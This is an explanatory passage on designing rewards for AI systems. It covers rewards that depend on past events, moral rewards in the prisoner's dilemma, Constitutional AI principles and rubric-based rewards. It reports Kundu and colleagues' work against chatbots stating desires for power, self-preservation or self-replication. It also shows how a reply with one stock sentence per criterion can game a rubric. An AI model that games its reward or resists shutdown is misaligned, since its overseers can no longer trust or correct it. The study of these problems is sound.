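Some ordinary goals break these conditions. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, provided each car's risk of a crash is at most 1% a year. Careful driving gives 10 trips a day and a risk of 0.5%, while fast driving gives 14 trips and a risk of 2%. The company prefers careful driving, because fast driving breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether a car works that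 year or stays parked. Fast driving then averages 7 trips with a risk of 1%, and careful driving averages 5 trips with a risk of 0.25%. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers fast driving. Adding the same chance of staying parked to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. The company could replace the limit with a penalty for each crash, but it would have to decide how many trips a crash is worth, which the limit made unnecessary.

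Completeness is harder to accept for moral goals. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some philosophers think happiness and justice cannot be compared, which is different from thinking them equally good. If a minister were indifferent between a policy that made people happier and one that made society more just, a small improvement to either would make her prefer it. If she still could not choose after the improvement, she had no ranking of the two. A reward function gives each policy a number, so it ranks them even if she does not. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not want to abandon rewards, but they think designers should know what they give up by using them.

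People's choices often violate the conditions too. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is separate from behaviour, so a person can pursue a consistent goal badly. This addresses the objection about human error, but it doesn't supply a ranking when the goal itself lacks one.

### A robot that must not change doors

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found goals that no reward can express if it depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms. Each room has a left door and a right door, and both lead to the other room. The designer will accept a robot that always uses the left door or one that always uses the right door, but not one that mixes them. (In the original example, the robot has to choose a different action in each state. Swapping the labels on the doors in one room turns that into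 this task.)

Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for the two doors in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. A robot that starts in the first room earns this on each round trip:

| Policy | Reward for a round trip |
|---|---|
| Always left | L₁ + γL₂ |
| Always right | R₁ + γR₂ |
| Left, then right | L₁ + γR₂ |
| Right, then left | R₁ + γL₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to L₁ + R₁ + γ(L₂ + R₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Because the totals are equal, the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. With γ = 0.9, for example, a designer could set L₁ = 1, R₁ = 0, L₂ = 0 and R₂ = 1.11. Always going left and always going right would then earn about 1 each, as intended, but going left and then right, which is unacceptable, would earn about 2.

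The difficulty disappears if the state also records which door the robot used last. The designer can then give 1 point for using the same door again and 0 for changing. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always uses the same door earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A robot that changes doors once, on its second move, earns 8.1, and one that changes every time earns 0.

The original task breaks Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, because the better door in the second room depends on what the robot did in the first. In a shorter account of the same research, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should walk all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the robot was already going.

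Designers do not always have to add the memory by hand. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that converts a problem whose reward depends on past events into an equivalent one with an ordinary reward. But the added memory can greatly increase the number of states. Recording the last ten choices of door multiplies it by 1,024, and recording the last twenty multiplies it by more than a million.

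A designer needs to know which parts of the past matter to the goal. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, suggest that an agent's goals determine which differences it should represent. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes as the same, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that takes a finite environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either produces a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tried it on randomly chosen tasks in environments with four states and three actions. Rewards could express fewer tasks when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer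 has to know where the agent will operate.

These limits matter less for a chatbot than for the robot with two doors. A chatbot's input usually contains the whole conversation, and developers often score complete replies, so a reward can favour replies that use either British or American spelling throughout over replies that mix them. The lack of a ranking is a more serious problem. Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents. Somebody therefore has to decide which of two outcomes is fairer before a designer can reward fairness.

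### Duty and total benefit in the prisoner's dilemma

Moral philosophy can supply that ranking in a simple game such as the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the *iterated* version, the players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

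*MoralReason* (2025) discusses experiments in which Tennant and colleagues trained language model agents on this game with rewards based on moral theories. Their duty-based reward penalises the agent for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. Their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the opponent cooperates in the current round:

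| Opponent's previous move | Agent's move now | Agent's own points | Duty-based reward | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Cooperated | Defect | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| Defected | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Defected | Defect | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the opponent has just cooperated, both moral rewards are higher when the agent cooperates. If the opponent has just defected, the utilitarian reward is still 2 points higher for cooperating, but the duty-based reward is the same for either move because the agent owes a defector nothing. Like the reward for using the same door, the duty-based reward requires memory, in this case of the opponent's previous move.

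The utilitarian and duty-based rewards disagree most clearly when the opponent always defects. If the agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the opponent gets 4, a total of 4. If it defects, each player gets 1, a total of 2. The utilitarian reward therefore teaches the agent to cooperate every round and be exploited, while the duty-based reward never penalises it for defecting against this opponent. Someone might reasonably choose either rule, but the game can't show which one is right. The utilitarian sum also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. That is easy to accept in a game, but nobody has a common scale for the benefits that different people get from a chatbot's advice.

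Tennant and colleagues found that a model could learn these strategies and apply some of them in similar games. *MoralReason* objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove much about moral behaviour in general. It also notes that the training considered only the agent's final choices, not its reasoning. An agent that had learned only a narrow rule about which symbol to print after another would earn the same reward as one that had learned something like fairness.

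*Pedagogical Games* provides stronger evidence that the effect can spread. It trained a language model only on games played with numbers, with no moral language, and then tested it in interactive settings that had no obvious similarity to the games. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to something they all share. Training on two-player games in which players reciprocate each other's moves did not have this effect. The games also had to suit the model's abilities. A designer who has settled on a moral formula therefore still has to choose the situations in which the agent learns it, and that choice may determine whether the training changes the agent's behavior in other settings.

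### Written principles judged by a model

Most moral questions have no set scoring rule. Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, uses written principles instead of a formula. A language model compares pairs of replies using these principles, and its judgments replace some or all of the human comparisons used in ordinary RLHF.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Developers first collect questions that might bring out behaviour they want to discourage, such as a question about whether the chatbot would resist being switched off. One model writes two replies to each question. A second model, the judge, is given the question, both replies and a principle chosen at random from a short list, and picks the better reply in a multiple-choice format. The developers train a reward model on the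 probabilities the judge assigned to each answer, then use that reward model to train the chatbot.

Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to reply A and 0.2 to reply B, with the rest going to words that are not valid answers. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. Under the Bradley-Terry formula from the backflip experiment, the reward model matches them when it scores A about 1.1 points higher than B, since e^1.1 is about 3, the ratio of 0.75 to 0.25. The reward therefore depends on how confident the judge is as well as on which reply it chooses.

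Kundu and colleagues tested whether a model needs detailed principles or can work out the details from something like "do what's best for humanity". They first wrote specific principles against five traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and insistence on having a self-identity. They then replaced these with principles that mentioned only the good of humanity, such as choosing the reply that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer, or the reply that is less of a threat to humanity.

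In the cleanest comparison, the two reward models learned from the same questions and pairs of replies, so only the principles differed. The researchers tested them on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, that asked whether the model would make a particular statement, typically one expressing a wish to reshape politics and the economy to suit its own goals. The model trained on the good of humanity did slightly worse on average than the one trained on specific rules, though it came close on some traits. It did worst on insistence on a self-identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time (guessing would score 50%). Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to what is good for humanity, so the principle gives less guidance about it.

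The general principles also did well on more familiar kinds of harm. On 500 pairs of replies, the resulting reward models identified the less harmful reply more accurately than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. But Kundu and colleagues included only pairs on which four crowdworkers agreed. This made the labels more reliable but also removed the cases where people interpret "harmless" differently, so the test could not measure how well a general principle works in those cases.

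Crowdworkers found a chatbot trained on the general principles almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with explicit rules against harm. The chatbot trained on general principles was also much less likely to state a desire for power or survival. These tests measured what the chatbot said, and Kundu and colleagues do not claim that such systems have desires. A chatbot that never claims to want power might still behave badly when given a long task and access to other software.

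The system also had more guidance than the phrase "a single principle" suggests. The good of humanity was worded in nine different ways, the judge saw worked examples of the task, and the chatbot learned to be helpful from human comparisons. The largest models, with 175 billion parameters, could use the general principles to recognise most of the traits, but those with 52 billion or fewer could not. These models date from 2023, so the threshold is mainly of historical interest. The result showed that a model could fill in much of what a vague principle left out.

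Later researchers have used both long and short lists. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) calls the one-line instruction to do what is best for humanity very effective and uses it as a baseline for judging other principles. *C3AI* (2025) selected 15 of 58 of Anthropic's principles to train a model. The 15 include "Humanity First" and "Harm Reduction", but also four separate principles on cultural sensitivity. Anyone who shortens such a list has to decide which concerns the remaining principles already cover, and people from different cultures may disagree about that.

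Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms. They also saw a serious drawback in a very short list, which leaves important moral questions to a model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. For instance, the nine wordings do not state whether a chatbot should help a journalist obtain leaked documents, so the judge has to decide. The reward model then learns that decision without any record of the reason for it.

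### Mark schemes as rewards

A *rubric* settles more of these questions in advance. It works like the mark scheme for an exam, listing what a good answer should contain and how much each item is worth. In 2025 researchers began using rubrics as rewards for tasks such as medical advice, where a program cannot simply compare the answer with a known one. A language model judges whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

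r = Σ_j w_j c_j / Σ_j w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a user writes that her father died on Monday, that she is due to give a talk on Friday, and that she doesn't know what to do. "Be helpful" could mean many things here. A designer might turn it into four criteria and use them to score three replies:

| Criterion | Weight | Tips for preparing the talk | Short and sympathetic | One sentence on everything |
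|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges her father's death | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her it is reasonable to postpone | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests what to write to the organiser | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Explains how to cope if she gives the talk | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.2** | **0.6** | **1.0** |

A single overall grade would give the designer less information than a rubric. If a judge gave the first two replies 6 out of 10, nobody could tell whether it had detected the missing sympathy or let the practical tips offset it. Overall grades can also be too coarse for training. If every reply in a group gets a 6, GRPO has no differences to learn from, while a rubric may still give the replies different scores. A rubric also lets a user who disagrees with the result object to a particular criterion.

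There is some evidence that judges are harder to exploit when they do more than give a number. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a companion chatbot that improved more steadily when its judge reasoned in words, though the reasoning may not have been the only cause. They did not test rubrics.

The last column of the table shows how a chatbot could exploit the rubric. A reply with one stock sentence for each criterion gets full marks, though a grieving person might find it cold. The designer could add a criterion that the reply must sound sincere, but then the judge has to decide what counts as sincere, which is the kind of vague judgement the rubric was meant to replace. Software tests have the same weakness when they check each feature separately but don't check whether the whole program works.

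Two judges can also apply the same rubric differently. Suppose the reply with tips for the talk begins "Sorry for your loss". One judge might count this as acknowledging the death, which raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.5, while another might consider it too perfunctory to count. Training on the first judge's verdicts would teach the chatbot that this phrase is enough to earn the higher reward. Splitting the goal into smaller questions narrows such disagreements but does not remove them. In the research by Buyl and colleagues mentioned earlier, people had a lot of freedom in interpreting even the written principles they had been given.

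The weights can matter more than the verdicts. Suppose a fourth reply shows no sympathy but meets both practical criteria. It scores 0.4, less than the sympathetic reply's 0.6. If the designer had given the practical criteria a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 2, the scores would be reversed, even though the judge's verdicts were the same. The user did ask what to do, so a designer could defend either set of weights.

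Adding up the weights also lets a reply make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. This is reasonable for sympathy and practical advice, but less so for a warning that a medicine could be dangerous. A designer can instead give 0 to any reply that omits the warning. This rule can be part of a reward because it applies to each reply separately, unlike the taxi company's limit on its average risk. Somebody still has to decide which criteria are important enough to need such a rule.

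### Understanding the words and choosing an interpretation

Today's language models can discuss kindness, fairness and the good of humanity in detail, which weakens one old worry about goals stated in words. The early argument over smiling faces concerned a machine that might know what its designers meant but get its reward from a crude recogniser. When a language model judges by a written principle, its knowledge of what the words mean helps determine the reward. Kundu and colleagues' results support the hope that such a judge can apply a broad principle to cases its writers did not list.

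That knowledge protects a chatbot from gross misreadings only as long as the judge remains reliable, including on the unusual replies that training can produce. A judge that understands language better should make fewer mistakes.

People can understand the principle "what is best for humanity" and agree on the facts, yet still disagree about what to do. Suppose a health service can afford one of two programmes. The first would save 100 people aged about 80, who would live another five years on average. The second would save 20 children, who would live another 60. The first saves five times as many lives, but the second saves 1,200 years of life compared with 500. Someone who thinks every life counts equally may choose the first programme, while someone who counts years of life may choose the second.

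When a judge applying the principle is unsure which answer is better, training can remove that doubt from the chatbot's answers. Suppose the judge gives a 60% probability that the programme for older people is better. The reward model then learns to score that recommendation about 0.41 points higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the chatbot used to recommend each programme half the time, and the penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour has strength α = 0.1, the best policy recommends the programme for older people about 98% of the time.

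The 60% also needs a source, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the concern that a model will fill in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may represent some perspectives better than others. This bias is hard to detect before the system is in use. It would be especially hard to detect for developers who share the better-represented perspectives, because the judge's answers would seem like common sense to them.

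One possible answer is to let more people take part in writing the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes Constitutional AI and similar approaches as a possible route to alignment that is both scalable and democratic. People can read written principles, argue about them and vote on changes, such as whether a health adviser should count lives or years. This would be harder to do with hundreds of thousands of separate comparisons. But a principle may attract wide support because it is vague enough for each side to interpret in its own way. The judge would then still have to choose between those interpretations, even though the public had approved the wording.

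A designer could also leave such choices to the user by rewarding the chatbot for explaining both programmes and how they differ. Nobody then has to decide for everyone how to rank lives against years of life. This works less well when the chatbot has to act, since a system that allocates the health service's money can't fund both programmes. Someone also has to decide which disagreements the chatbot should leave open, since few people would want it to present both sides when a user asks whether to drive home drunk.
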